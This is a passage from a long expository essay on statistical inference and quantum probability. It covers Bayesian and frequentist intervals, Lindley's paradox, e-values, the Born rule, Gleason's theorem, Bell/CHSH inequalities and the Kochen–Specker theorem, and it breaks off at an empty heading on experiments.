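A Bayesian with this prior is 95 percent confident that θ lies between 0.462 and 0.909. A frequentist can't say the same of the interval from 0.428 to 0.945, because θ doesn't vary from one repetition to the next, so this interval either contains it or doesn't. The 95 percent describes the procedure that produced the interval.

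Credible intervals also have a long-run guarantee, but a weaker one. If a factory made coins with values of θ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and someone tossed each coin 12 times, 95 percent of the credible intervals would contain the coin's true θ. But for coins that all have the same θ, the intervals might never contain it. If θ is 0.001, for example, 12 tosses will usually give no heads, and the credible interval then starts at about 0.002. Any heads would move the interval higher, so no possible interval contains 0.001.

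A stated confidence can also be too low once the data are known. Peña and Berger use an example from Berger and Wolpert in which θ is at least 0 and less than 1, and an instrument reports θ exactly with probability 1 − θ and otherwise reports 0. If θ is 0.3, the rule "guess whatever it reports" is right 70 percent of the time. But when the report is 0.3, the guess is certainly right, because the only possible wrong report is 0. Quoting 70 percent at that point would ignore this information, although the figure is useful before the experiment as a description of the instrument.

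### Large samples

Bayesian credible intervals and frequentist confidence intervals usually converge as data accumulate. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior distribution approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the value of θ that makes the data most probable), with a standard deviation equal to that estimate's standard error.

With 900 heads in 1,200 tosses, the estimate is 0.750 and its standard error is 0.0125. The uniform prior and the prior that favoured nearly fair coins both give a posterior mean within 0.003 of the estimate and a posterior standard deviation of 0.0125. Even a frequentist who rejects both priors would therefore find that a 95 percent credible interval contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments.

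In its standard form, the theorem requires that the model be correct and vary smoothly with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and it must be possible to distinguish different parameter values using the data. The true value must lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge, so the theorem does not cover a two-headed coin, whose probability of heads is 1. The prior density must also be continuous and positive around the true value, which excludes any prior that rules that value out.

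Frequentist and Bayesian tests of an exact hypothesis can disagree even in large samples. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. The two-sided p-value for a fair coin is about 0.047, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects fairness. A Bayesian who starts with a credence of 1/2 in exact fairness, and spreads the rest evenly over all possible probabilities of heads, ends up about 92 percent confident that the coin is fair. The data are unlikely if the coin is fair, but they are even less likely under the alternative, which gives most of its probability to values far from 0.51. More tosses don't remove this disagreement, known as Lindley's paradox, because as the sample grows, a result that just reaches the 5 percent limit increasingly favours the exact hypothesis.

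### Methods without their usual interpretation

Interpretation therefore affects inference, but it doesn't settle which method to use, since a Bayesian can also ask how often a procedure goes wrong. Bjørnstad (2014), in another *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, defends the likelihood principle but still thinks it important to evaluate methods by their performance in repeated use. In his view, the principle only limits what such evaluations imply about the data actually observed. Backe (2022), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, argues that stopping rules still matter for judging in advance how reliable an experiment will be. A Bayesian can therefore consider error rates when designing a trial and ignore them when interpreting its results.

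Some objective Bayesians go further and let the plan influence the prior. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives equivalent results however one expresses the parameter. For the coin, it gives a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) if the plan is to toss 12 times, and to 1/((1 − θ)√θ) if the plan is to stop at the third tail. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability that θ is below 1/2 is about 0.039 under the first plan and 0.025 under the second. These Bayesians give hypotheses probabilities and yet violate the likelihood principle. (The second prior has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution by Kolmogorov's axioms, although the posterior is.)

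Frequentists can also borrow from Bayesians, using a prior to construct a procedure and then checking its error rates. A commenter on the LessWrong post considered interpretation and inference two separate debates, which fits these cases better than the post's own diagnosis. The interpretations differ on whether "the probability that this coin is fair" means anything, but someone who accepts that it does must still decide how much weight to give long-run performance.

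### Evidence as winnings

Since about 2020, statisticians have developed a third approach, which measures evidence by the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) calls e-values "statistical cousins of p-values", though a large e-value, like a small p-value, is evidence against the hypothesis.

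Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stakes half of their money on heads at every toss, at even odds. Each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler expects no gain. After 9 heads and 3 tails, they have

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ ≈ $4.81.

This is an e-value of 4.81, and it is the same under both stopping plans. Jean Ville proved that a gambler betting on a fair coin has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20, even if they look at the total after every toss and stop whenever they like. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis only when the e-value is 20 or more will therefore reject a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, without fixing a sample size in advance.

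However, e-values usually require stronger data than p-values do. Half was the best fixed fraction to stake on a coin that landed heads three quarters of the time, but it left the gambler well short of $20, even though one of the p-values was below 0.05. The gambler must also choose the strategy before seeing the tosses it applies to.

This flexibility matters when one study leads to another. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss is encouraged and pays for 30 more patients. Neither pooling the patients nor combining the p-values in the standard ways gives a valid result, because the first batch's result prompted the second batch. Even if the boss changes his mind and stops at 50, the original p-value may be invalid, since a different result would have led to a larger trial. With e-values, the researchers can multiply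 the results of the two batches. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) points to another advantage of e-values, since ordinary p-values guarantee valid inference only if the researcher fixes the significance level in advance.

A prior can serve as a betting strategy. If the gambler divides the first dollar evenly among strategies for every θ from 1/2 to 1, they end with $2.73, which equals the Bayes factor. A Bayesian multiplies the odds against a fair coin by 2.73, while a frequentist compares the winnings with the threshold of 20 and finds them far too small. A poorly chosen prior will lose money, but it can't raise the rate of false alarms. When the null hypothesis covers a range of values, the agreement is less general because a Bayes factor usually meets the e-value condition only on average over the prior.

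E-values don't always need a believable alternative. If a compression program such as zip can shorten a record of coin tosses by 10 bits, the result is an e-value of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 against a fair coin, even though nobody thinks that zip describes how the coin works. But different betting strategies give different e-values for the same data, and a low one may only mean that the bets were small. Someone who never bets keeps their $1, an e-value of 1, whatever the coin does. Chugg and colleagues compare the main measures of evidence on 21 criteria from the rival traditions and find that no single e-value satisfies them all.

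Shafer and Vovk have built a theory of probability on such games. They define the upper price of an event as the least money a gambler must start with to be sure of reaching $1 if the event happens, without risking debt. For two heads in a row with a fair coin, this is $0.25, because staking everything on heads twice turns $0.25 into $1. In place of Cournot's principle, they assume that no strategy chosen in advance will multiply a gambler's money by a large factor. De Finetti used bets to measure the bettor's own credences, whereas Shafer and Vovk use them to test someone else's odds. The test doesn't require similar trials. A weather forecaster may announce a different probability of rain every day, and a gambler who turns $1 into $1,000 at those odds has discredited the forecasts.

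Upper prices match ordinary probabilities when the game offers enough bets. When it doesn't, they can violate additivity. Suppose the forecaster sells only tickets on rain, at $0.60 for a $1 prize. Buying one of these tickets is the cheapest way to be sure of $1 if there is heavy rain, or if there is light rain. Heavy rain, light rain and rain of any kind therefore all have an upper price of $0.60.

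## Quantum probability: amplitudes, the Born rule and the algebra of events

Quantum physics also seems to violate additivity, in an experiment where a single photon (a particle of light) can take two paths. Physicists calculate the probabilities in such experiments from amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative and so can cancel each other out.

### Two paths to a detector

Elitzur and Vaidman (1993), in *Quantum Mechanical Interaction-Free Measurements*, describe an interferometer, a device that splits a beam of light and brings it back together. The beam first meets a half-silvered mirror, which sends half the light along each of two paths. Ordinary mirrors then guide the two paths to a second half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side of it, D1 and D2. If the experimenter sends in one photon at a time, these are the probabilities:

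| Open paths | D1 fires | D2 fires | Photon absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lower only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one path blocked, the photon behaves as if it had an even chance of going either way at each half-silvered mirror. The obstacle absorbs it half the time, and each detector fires with probability 1/4. With both paths open, D1 always fires, although adding the 1/4 from each path would give a probability of only 1/2. D2 never fires, so opening the second path stops photons from reaching it.

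Quantum theory assigns an amplitude to each way in which an event can happen. An amplitude is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and an angle, its phase. To find a probability, one multiplies the amplitudes of successive steps, adds the totals for the different paths, and squares the length of the result. Each half-silvered mirror contributes a factor of length 1/√2, so each path has an amplitude of length 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. Reflections also change the phase. Leaving out phase changes that both paths share, which don't affect the probabilities, the amplitudes are

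D1: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the probability is 1² = 1

D2: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the probability is 0² = 0.

With one path blocked, only one amplitude of length 1/2 remains for each detector, and its square is 1/4. In general, if two amplitudes have lengths a and b and their phases differ by θ, the probability is

a² + b² + 2ab cos θ.

The last term, called the interference term, is the difference between the probability with both paths open and the sum of the single-path probabilities. It is +1/2 for D1 and −1/2 for D2.

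*Interference in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes the physicist Rafael Sorkin's hierarchy of sum rules, in which quantum probabilities violate ordinary additivity but obey a weaker rule for three paths. Suppose three paths lead to a detector, each with amplitude 1/3. The probability that the detector fires is 1/9 with one path open, 4/9 with two and 1 with all three. Adding the three two-path probabilities and subtracting the three single-path ones gives 12/9 − 3/9 = 1, which matches the probability with all three paths open, so the interference comes entirely from pairs of paths.

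### The faulty substitution

*Quantum Measurement Trees, I* (2025) reports that people generally think interference contradicts the laws of probability. *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008) attributes the contradiction to the additivity axiom and concludes that "nature simply does not conform to it". Andrew Gelman, who later defended the axiomatic view, wrote in *Classical probability does not apply to quantum systems* (2013) that a similar two-slit experiment violates the laws of joint probability.

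Writing out the conditions shows where the contradiction comes from. If the photon takes exactly one of the two paths, the law of total probability gives

P(D1 | both open) = P(D1 and upper | both open) + P(D1 and lower | both open).

One gets 1/2 only by replacing the first term on the right with P(D1 | only upper open) and the second with P(D1 | only lower open). Nothing in the axioms permits this, because the conditions are different. Bernard Koopman made this kind of objection in 1957, and *The rule of conditional probability is valid in quantum theory* (2020) repeats it in reply to Gelman and a co-author. According to *Relational causality and classical probability* (2014), Leslie Ballentine concluded in 1986 that Richard Feynman's two-slit argument rested on "an incorrect application of probability theory".

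The substitution relies on the plausible assumption that an obstacle on the lower path doesn't affect a photon on the upper one. *The Entropic Dynamics Approach to the Paradigmatic Quantum Mechanical Phenomena* (2019) rejects this assumption, attributing its failure to non-local effects. If the photon does take a single path, then a photon on the upper path always reaches D1 when both paths are open, but only half the time when the lower path is blocked.

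Elitzur and Vaidman use this dependence to test whether an object is blocking a path. D2 never fires when both paths are open, so if it fires, something must be blocking one of them, and the detected photon did not hit it. They imagine a bomb that a single photon would set off. If a working bomb is placed on one path, it explodes with probability 1/2, and D2 fires without an explosion with probability 1/4. If D1 fires instead, the experimenter can send another photon. The total probability of finding a working bomb without exploding it is then 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

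Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, instead locate the mistake in the assumption that "upper" and "lower" are mutually exclusive. In their view the photon takes both paths at once, so the addition rule does not apply. Their account differs from Ballentine's over what the photon does, but neither requires changing the axiom.

*Why interference phenomena do not capture the essence of quantum theory* (2021) also reproduces the interferometer's behaviour with ordinary probabilities, using a toy theory in which each path has a phase as well as a number of photons, so even an empty path can affect the outcome. Interference by itself therefore doesn't refute Kolmogorov's axioms. If a detector records which path the photon takes without absorbing it, the interference disappears and D1 fires with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as the law of total probability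 requires for recorded events. As *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (2009) notes, Feynman said in 1951 that "the concept of probability is not altered in quantum mechanics", though he thought the method of calculating probabilities had changed.

### States, projections and the Born rule

Polarised light illustrates this method. A photon's polarisation is a direction at right angles to its path, and a polarising filter also has a direction. *Quantum Probability and Quantum Information Theory* (Maassen, 2026) starts from the rule that a photon polarised at an angle α to the filter passes through with probability cos² α. This probability is 1 at 0°, 3/4 at 30°, 1/2 at 45° and 0 at 90°.

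The photon's state vector is an arrow of length 1 that represents its polarisation. The arrow's shadow on the filter's direction has length cos α, which is the amplitude for passing through. A projection takes such a shadow onto a line, a plane or a larger flat space through the origin. In quantum theory, events are projections. For example, "the photon passes a filter at 30 degrees" corresponds to the projection onto a line at that angle. The certain event is I, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the impossible event shrinks every vector to zero. If P is an event, "not P" is I − P, the projection onto everything perpendicular to P's line or space.

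State vectors belong to a Hilbert space, a vector space in which lengths and angles are defined and components can be complex. Its dimension is the number of results that the most detailed measurement can distinguish. The dimension is two for polarisation, since a photon either passes a filter or doesn't, and infinite for position.

Sometimes a physicist knows only that a source produces various state vectors with certain probabilities. A density operator W describes this by averaging the projections P₁, P₂, … onto those vectors, using the probabilities t₁, t₂, … as weights:

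W = t₁P₁ + t₂P₂ + …

If the source always produces the same state vector, W is the projection onto that vector. The general Born rule is then

probability of P = Tr(WP).

In two dimensions, W and P are 2 × 2 tables of numbers, or matrices, and the trace, Tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. For a filter at 30 degrees, P has rows (3/4, √3/4) and (√3/4, 1/4). For a horizontally polarised photon, at 0 degrees, W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Their product has 3/4 in the top left corner and 0 in the bottom right, so the trace is 3/4, which agrees with cos² 30°.

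Suppose a source produces horizontal and vertical photons equally often. W then has rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), and the Born rule gives a photon probability 1/2 of passing any filter. A photon polarised at 45 degrees also has probability 1/2 of passing a horizontal filter, but it is certain to pass a 45-degree filter. A superposition of horizontal and vertical is therefore different from not knowing which of the two a photon is. A source that produces photons at 45 and 135 degrees equally often has the same W as the horizontal-and-vertical source, so no measurement of single photons can distinguish the two sources.

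### One measurement context

In a single measurement context, the possible results correspond to mutually perpendicular projections that add up to I. The Born rule never gives a negative number, and it gives the certain event I probability Tr(WI) = Tr(W) = 1. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so the probabilities of perpendicular projections add. For a photon polarized at 30 degrees to the horizontal, "horizontal" and "vertical" have probabilities cos² 30° = 3/4 and sin² 30° = 1/4, which sum to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem. Additivity also holds for infinite sequences of perpendicular projections, so Kolmogorov's axioms, including countable additivity, hold within any one context.

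Several quantities can share a context if their projections commute, meaning that PQ = QP. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, "P and Q" is then the projection PQ, and "P or Q" is P + Q − PQ. Taking traces gives the usual rule for overlapping events. Accardi's *Axioms for Quantum Probability* (2006) likewise describes the theory as entirely classical when restricted to compatible measurements.

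The differences appear when one considers all the contexts together. *There is No Quantum World* (Bub, 2025) describes quantum events as a collection of Boolean algebras, each of which obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The algebras overlap but don't fit together into a single larger Boolean algebra, and each measurement selects one of them.

### Spin and the distributive law

Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any axis gives one of two results. Call these "up" and "down" for a vertical axis and "right" and "left" for a horizontal one. Opposite results correspond to perpendicular state vectors, so one can write

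up = (1, 0), down = (0, 1), right = (1/√2, 1/√2), left = (1/√2, −1/√2).

An electron in the state "up" has probability (1/√2)² = 1/2 of giving "right".

In 1936, Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a meaning for "and" and "or" that covers all projections, whether or not they commute. "P and Q" projects onto the vectors that the two spaces share, while "P or Q" projects onto the smallest space that contains both. Lines through the origin in different directions share only the zero vector, so "up and right" is impossible, and so is "up and left". But "right or left" covers the whole plane and is certain. Therefore

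up and (right or left) = up

(up and right) or (up and left) = impossible.

The distributive law of ordinary logic makes these two expressions equivalent, but for an electron in the state "up", one has probability 1 and the other 0.

The rule for overlapping events also fails. If the state is "down", then "up" has probability 0 and "right" has probability 1/2, but "up or right" covers the whole plane and has probability 1. Holik and colleagues report that von Neumann considered this rule crucial for interpreting probabilities as relative frequencies, since counts always satisfy it. But the failure isn't a counterexample to the frequency interpretation, because an experimenter can count "up" results in one series of electrons and "right" results in another, but can't count both jointly in any one series.

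Birkhoff and von Neumann suggested that the distributive law might be "the weakest link in the algebra of logic". In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam went further and claimed that "logic is as empirical as geometry". He thought quantum mechanics should lead people to give up the distributive law, just as physics had led them to revise Euclid's geometry. He held that every quantum paradox comes from misusing this law. In the interferometer, the misuse would be splitting "D1 fires" into "D1 fires and the photon took the upper path, or D1 fires and it took the lower path".

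That remedy seems more drastic than necessary, since the faulty substitution already explains the wrong answer for the interferometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Putnam's proposed solution to the measurement problem, the puzzle of how measurements come to have definite results, is widely regarded as mistaken. Accardi objects that quantum logicians never found a physically meaningful interpretation of "and" and "or" for projections that don't commute.

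The operational reply to Putnam is that projections describe possible measurement results, not properties that a system has whether or not anyone measures it. On this view, the distributive law fails because some measurements can't be performed together, and this failure has no consequences for logic itself.

Holik and colleagues give an example that supports this reply, although they use it for another purpose. One experiment shows whether a firefly in a room is shining on the left, on the right or not at all, and another shows whether it is shining at the front, at the back or not at all. Only one of the two may be done. If "and" and "or" are defined from these testable events alone, "left and (front or back)" is just "left", because a firefly shining on the left must be at the front or the back. But no permitted test corresponds to "left and front" or "left and back", so the distributive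 law fails even though the firefly is an ordinary object with a definite position.

The operational reply does not explain why quantum events have exactly the structure of projections on a Hilbert space. The mathematician George Mackey derived much of the theory from six fairly natural axioms but needed a seventh to introduce Hilbert space, and he admitted in 1963 that this seventh axiom seemed "entirely ad hoc".

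### Gleason's theorem

Given that events are projections, there is much less freedom in choosing their probabilities. Suppose that a function v assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every projection, gives I the value 1, and is additive for perpendicular projections, including infinite sequences of them. In 1957, the mathematician Andrew Gleason proved that if the Hilbert space has more than two dimensions, there is a density operator W such that

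v(P) = Tr(WP) for every projection P.

The Born rule is therefore the only rule that meets these conditions. Kolmogorov's axioms leave the probabilities of a die's faces open, but in quantum theory, certainty about the result of one maximally detailed measurement fixes the probabilities for all the others. Bub quotes von Neumann's 1954 remark that probability in quantum mechanics is "uniquely given from the start". Gleason's theorem also implies that v cannot take only the values 0 and 1, which matters for theories in which measurements reveal values fixed in advance.

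The theorem fails in two dimensions because each direction in a plane has only one direction perpendicular to it. Different contexts then have no results in common, and additivity requires only that each pair of probabilities sum to 1. *Summing to Uncertainty* (Zhang, 2026) gives another rule that meets this requirement, which raises the lengths of the amplitudes to the fourth power instead of squaring them, then divides each by the total. For a photon at 30 degrees to a filter, the squares of the amplitudes are 3/4 and 1/4, so this rule gives (9/16)/(9/16 + 1/16) = 0.9 for passing and 0.1 for not passing, while the Born rule gives 0.75 and 0.25.

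In three dimensions, a direction z can belong to many contexts, because one can rotate the perpendicular directions x and y around it. Take a state vector halfway between x and z. The squares of its components along x, y and z are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the fourth-power rule gives the result z a probability of

(1/4) / (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) = 1/2.

If the experimenter rotates x and y by 45 degrees, the squares become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the probability of z becomes

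(1/4) / (1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The Born rule gives 1/2 both times. Gleason's theorem excludes the fourth-power rule by assuming that a projection's probability doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures. Zhang notes that Gleason didn't state this assumption clearly, although modern discussions often mention it first. The assumption is substantial because measuring z with different partners requires different experimental arrangements.

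Additivity is a separate assumption from context independence. Giving every line in a plane the value 1/4 and the whole plane the value 1 makes probabilities independent of context, but the values of two perpendicular lines then sum to 1/2 instead of 1. Zhang argues that five prominent derivations of the Born rule, including Gleason's, all need additivity in some form. For example, David Deutsch's derivation from the preferences of a rational gambler assumes that a reward of a + b is worth the same as separate rewards of a and b, much as Dutch book arguments assume that the prices of bets add. Gleason's theorem therefore keeps Kolmogorov's addition rule and shows what follows from applying it in every context and requiring each event to have the same probability in every context that includes it.

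### Busch's extension

In *Quantum states and generalized observables*, Busch (2003) extends the result to two dimensions by considering more general measurements. Each outcome of such a measurement corresponds to an effect, an operator that lies between 0 and I but need not be a projection. Imperfect instruments and experiments that involve a random choice have outcomes of this kind. Busch assumes that v is additive for any effects that sum to at most I, even if they don't commute.

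His proof is much shorter than Gleason's. If an effect E is divided into n equal parts, each part must have the value v(E)/n, so multiplying an effect by a fraction multiplies its value by the same fraction. Because v is never negative, a larger effect can't have a smaller value, which extends this result to irrational multiples. Therefore v is linear, and every linear function of the required kind has the form Tr(WE).

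A photon example shows how this excludes the fourth-power rule. An experimenter chooses at random between filters at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and records whether a horizontally polarized photon passes. The three projections average to I/2, so passing has the same effect as heads on a fair coin unrelated to the photon, and should also have probability 1/2. The Born rule gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2, while the fourth-power rule gives (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4.

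The simpler proof requires a stronger assumption. Someone who doubts that a probability must be independent of context can also doubt that the filters and the coin must agree. *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (2018) weakens the assumption by showing that random choices among ordinary measurements, like the choice of filter here, are enough, so Busch's full range of measurements isn't necessary.

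### Lüders's rule and the order of measurements

The ratio formula for conditional probability needs an event "A and B", which quantum theory doesn't supply in a useful form when A and B don't commute. The usual substitute is a rule for how a measurement changes the state. If the result is P, then W becomes

PWP / Tr(WP),

and the probability that a later measurement gives Q is

Tr(PWPQ) / Tr(WP).

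If P and Q commute, this equals Tr(WPQ)/Tr(WP), the ratio formula. Physicists named the rule after Gerhart Lüders, who published it in 1951, but *Whose Projection Postulate?* (2024) points out that Paul Dirac had already stated it. Kirkpatrick explains in *Translation of G. Lüders' Über die Zustandsänderung durch den Meßprozeß* that Lüders was objecting to a rule of von Neumann's under which even a measurement that reveals nothing could change the state. *Sequences of projective measurements in generalized probabilistic models* (2014) calls Lüders's rule only one of many possible state changes. For example, the rule doesn't apply when a detector absorbs a photon, because no polarisation is left to describe.

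Under Lüders's rule, the order of measurements can affect the probabilities of their outcomes. A horizontally polarised photon never passes a vertical filter. If it first meets a filter at 45 degrees, it passes with probability 1/2 and leaves polarised at 45 degrees, so it then passes the vertical filter with probability 1/2. Adding the 45-degree filter before the vertical one therefore raises the photon's probability of getting through from 0 to 1/4, while adding it after leaves the probability at 0.

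The same thing happens with instruments that record a photon's polarisation and let it continue whatever the result. Suppose one instrument distinguishes horizontal from vertical and another distinguishes 45 from 135 degrees. For a photon that starts out horizontal, the joint results have these probabilities:

| Results | Diagonal instrument first | Horizontal/vertical instrument first |
|---|---|---|
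| Horizontal and 45° | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Horizontal and 135° | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Vertical and 45° | 1/4 | 0 |
| Vertical and 135° | 1/4 | 0 |

Lüders proved that an earlier measurement leaves the probabilities of a later one unchanged for every initial state if and only if their operators commute. Here the operators don't commute, and using the diagonal instrument first raises the probability of "vertical" from 0 to 1/2. Each column satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms by itself. But in a single probability space, "A and B" is the same event as "B and A" and has only one probability. Putting both columns in one space would require treating "vertical, then 45°" and "45°, then vertical" as different events and including the choice of order among the outcomes.

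## Whether one probability space can hold all quantum results

Quantum results always fit into one probability space if the choice of measurement counts as part of the outcome. It is harder to find a single joint distribution for all the quantities an experimenter could have measured, so that each measurement reveals a value that already existed. Quantum randomness would then be ignorance of those values, like not knowing which cards another player holds. Physicists call these unknown values hidden variables.

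One probability space can hold the results of a single measurement on one electron, but problems arise with two particles. For one electron, each axis is a separate context, so one can assign a value of "up" or "down" to every axis, chosen independently with the Born rule's probabilities. *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) describes another one-electron model, which the physicist John Bell constructed.

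### Boole's conditions of possible experience

In 1862, the mathematician George Boole studied what logic implies about the frequencies of related events. If 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red and 60 are wooden, at least 20 must be both, because otherwise there would be more than 100 balls. Boole called requirements like this "conditions of possible experience".

*Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) points out that frequencies can't violate these conditions if they all come from one sample. They can if someone counts red balls in one sample, wooden balls in a second, and balls that are both in a third. The violation might be due to chance, or the samples might come from different urns.

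The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky showed that the inequalities physicists use to test for hidden variables are conditions of the kind Boole described. Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, illustrates this using the probabilities quantum theory predicts for certain pairs of particles. Alice measures either a or a′ on one particle, and Bob measures either b or b′ on the other. Every result is 0 or 1.

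| Measurements | Both get 0 | Both get 1 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b′ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| a′ and b | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| a′ and b′ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Each row is an ordinary probability distribution, and any two rows that share a measurement give its outcomes the same probabilities. For example, measurement a gives 0 with probability 1/2 whether Bob measures b or b′, so Alice can't tell from her results which one he chose. Physicists call this property no-signalling.

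But no joint distribution for a, a′, b and b′ can produce all four rows. In the table, a always equals b, a differs from b′ with probability 1/4, and a′ differs from b with probability 1/4. When neither difference occurs, a′ = b = a = b′. So the probability that a′ differs from b′ could be at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, but in the last row it is 3/4.

### The CHSH inequality

This argument relies on a and b always being equal, which no real experiment achieves. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version of Bell's 1964 theorem that doesn't need perfect correlation. Their inequality is known as CHSH.

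Let Alice's possible results be A and A′ and Bob's be B and B′, each equal to +1 or −1. If all four have values, then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2. Under any joint distribution, its average must lie between these values:

−2 ≤ S ≤ 2, where S = E(AB) + E(AB′) + E(A′B) − E(A′B′).

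Here E(AB), the correlation between A and B, is the average of the product AB. It equals the probability that the two results agree minus the probability that they differ. For Abramsky's table, S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

The largest value quantum theory allows is higher still. Physicists can prepare two electrons in a state called the singlet, in which they always give opposite results along the same axis. If the axes are at an angle θ to each other, the correlation is −cos θ. Suppose Alice measures at 0° for A or 90° for A′, and Bob at −135° for B or 135° for B′. Their axes are 135° apart for the first three pairs and 45° apart for A′ and B′, so

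S = 1/√2 + 1/√2 + 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The difference can also be expressed as a success rate. A trial succeeds if the results agree, except when Alice and Bob measure A′ and B′, in which case the results must differ. Any fixed set of values meets this requirement for at most three of the four pairs of measurements. If Alice and Bob choose their measurements at random, a joint distribution therefore allows success in at most 75 percent of trials, whereas measurements on the singlet succeed in about 85 percent.

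### Fine's theorem

If a joint distribution exists, the CHSH inequality holds. The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that the converse is also true, provided all variants of the inequality hold. The minus sign in S can go on any of the four terms, and each version has an upper and a lower limit, which makes eight inequalities. Halliwell's *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (2014) states that, assuming no-signalling, given probabilities for the four measurable pairs come from a joint distribution for A, A′, B and B′ if and only if all eight inequalities hold. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Quantum Realizability of Correlations* (2025) also gives a version of the theorem for cases where only the four correlations are known.

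One of Halliwell's proofs uses a mechanical model. An object splits into two pieces that spin in opposite directions, and each detector records only whether its piece's spin points towards or away from a chosen axis. If every direction of spin is equally likely, the correlation between results for axes an angle θ apart is −1 + θ/90°. At the angles used for the singlet, the correlations are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, so S is exactly 2.

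To match other correlations, one first spreads the four axes out in a plane like a fan to set three of the angles correctly. One then folds the outer axes out of the plane until the fourth angle is right. This is possible exactly when the CHSH inequalities hold. Halliwell's proof covers the case where each single result has probability 1/2, as it does for the singlet.

Fine's theorem shows that results violate one of the inequalities exactly when they have no joint distribution. Testing for this is easy with four quantities but gets harder as their number grows. Pitowsky proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Abramsky and Lucien Hardy still found a common form for all the inequalities. When a joint distribution exists, the probabilities of a set of statements about the results can't add up to more than the largest number of those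 statements that can be true together. At most three of "a = b", "a = b′", "a′ = b" and "a′ ≠ b′" can be true, but in Abramsky's table their probabilities add up to 3.25.

### The Kochen–Specker theorem

Only certain quantum states produce statistics that violate the CHSH inequality. The Kochen–Specker theorem establishes a similar conclusion for every state, without using statistics. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published it in 1967, a year after Bell published his own version. Both results follow from Gleason's theorem, but Asher Peres and David Mermin developed a much shorter proof around 1990.

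The proof uses nine quantities, each with the value +1 or −1. X₁, Y₁ and Z₁ are one particle's spins along three perpendicular axes, and X₂, Y₂ and Z₂ are another's. The product X₁X₂ is +1 if the two spins along x agree and −1 if they differ. An experimenter can measure this product without finding out either spin.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
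| Row 2 | X₂ | X₁ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Row 3 | Z₁X₂ | X₁Z₂ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Product of column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

According to quantum theory, an experimenter can measure the three quantities in any row or column together, and their values always have the product shown. If all nine quantities had fixed values, multiplying the three row products would give +1 for the product of all nine, but multiplying the three column products would give −1. No set of values can therefore satisfy all six conditions. This rules out a joint distribution, because there is no possible outcome for it to assign a probability to.

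Like Gleason's theorem, the proof assumes that context makes no difference, so a quantity has the same value whether one measures it with the others in its row or column. Bell questioned this assumption, and without it there would be no contradiction.

He and the philosopher Grete Hermann had a stronger objection to John von Neumann's 1932 proof. Von Neumann had assumed that the value of a sum always equals the sum of the values, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. For one electron, X + Y is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between the two axes, so measuring it gives √2 or −√2. But adding two values of +1 or −1 can give only −2, 0 or 2. Quantum theory requires only that the *averages* add, and Mermin calls von Neumann's assumption "silly". The proof from the square avoids this mistake because it combines only values that an experimenter can measure together.

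*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn the square into an experimental test. The test adds the average products for the three rows and first two columns, then subtracts the average for column 3. Fixed values can give at most 4, while quantum theory predicts 6. However, the test requires further assumptions, particularly that an instrument measures the same property in both contexts. A classical measurement could also disturb the other values. CHSH experiments have an advantage here, because Alice and Bob can be so far apart that no signal about one person's choice could reach the other in time.

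### What the experiments found

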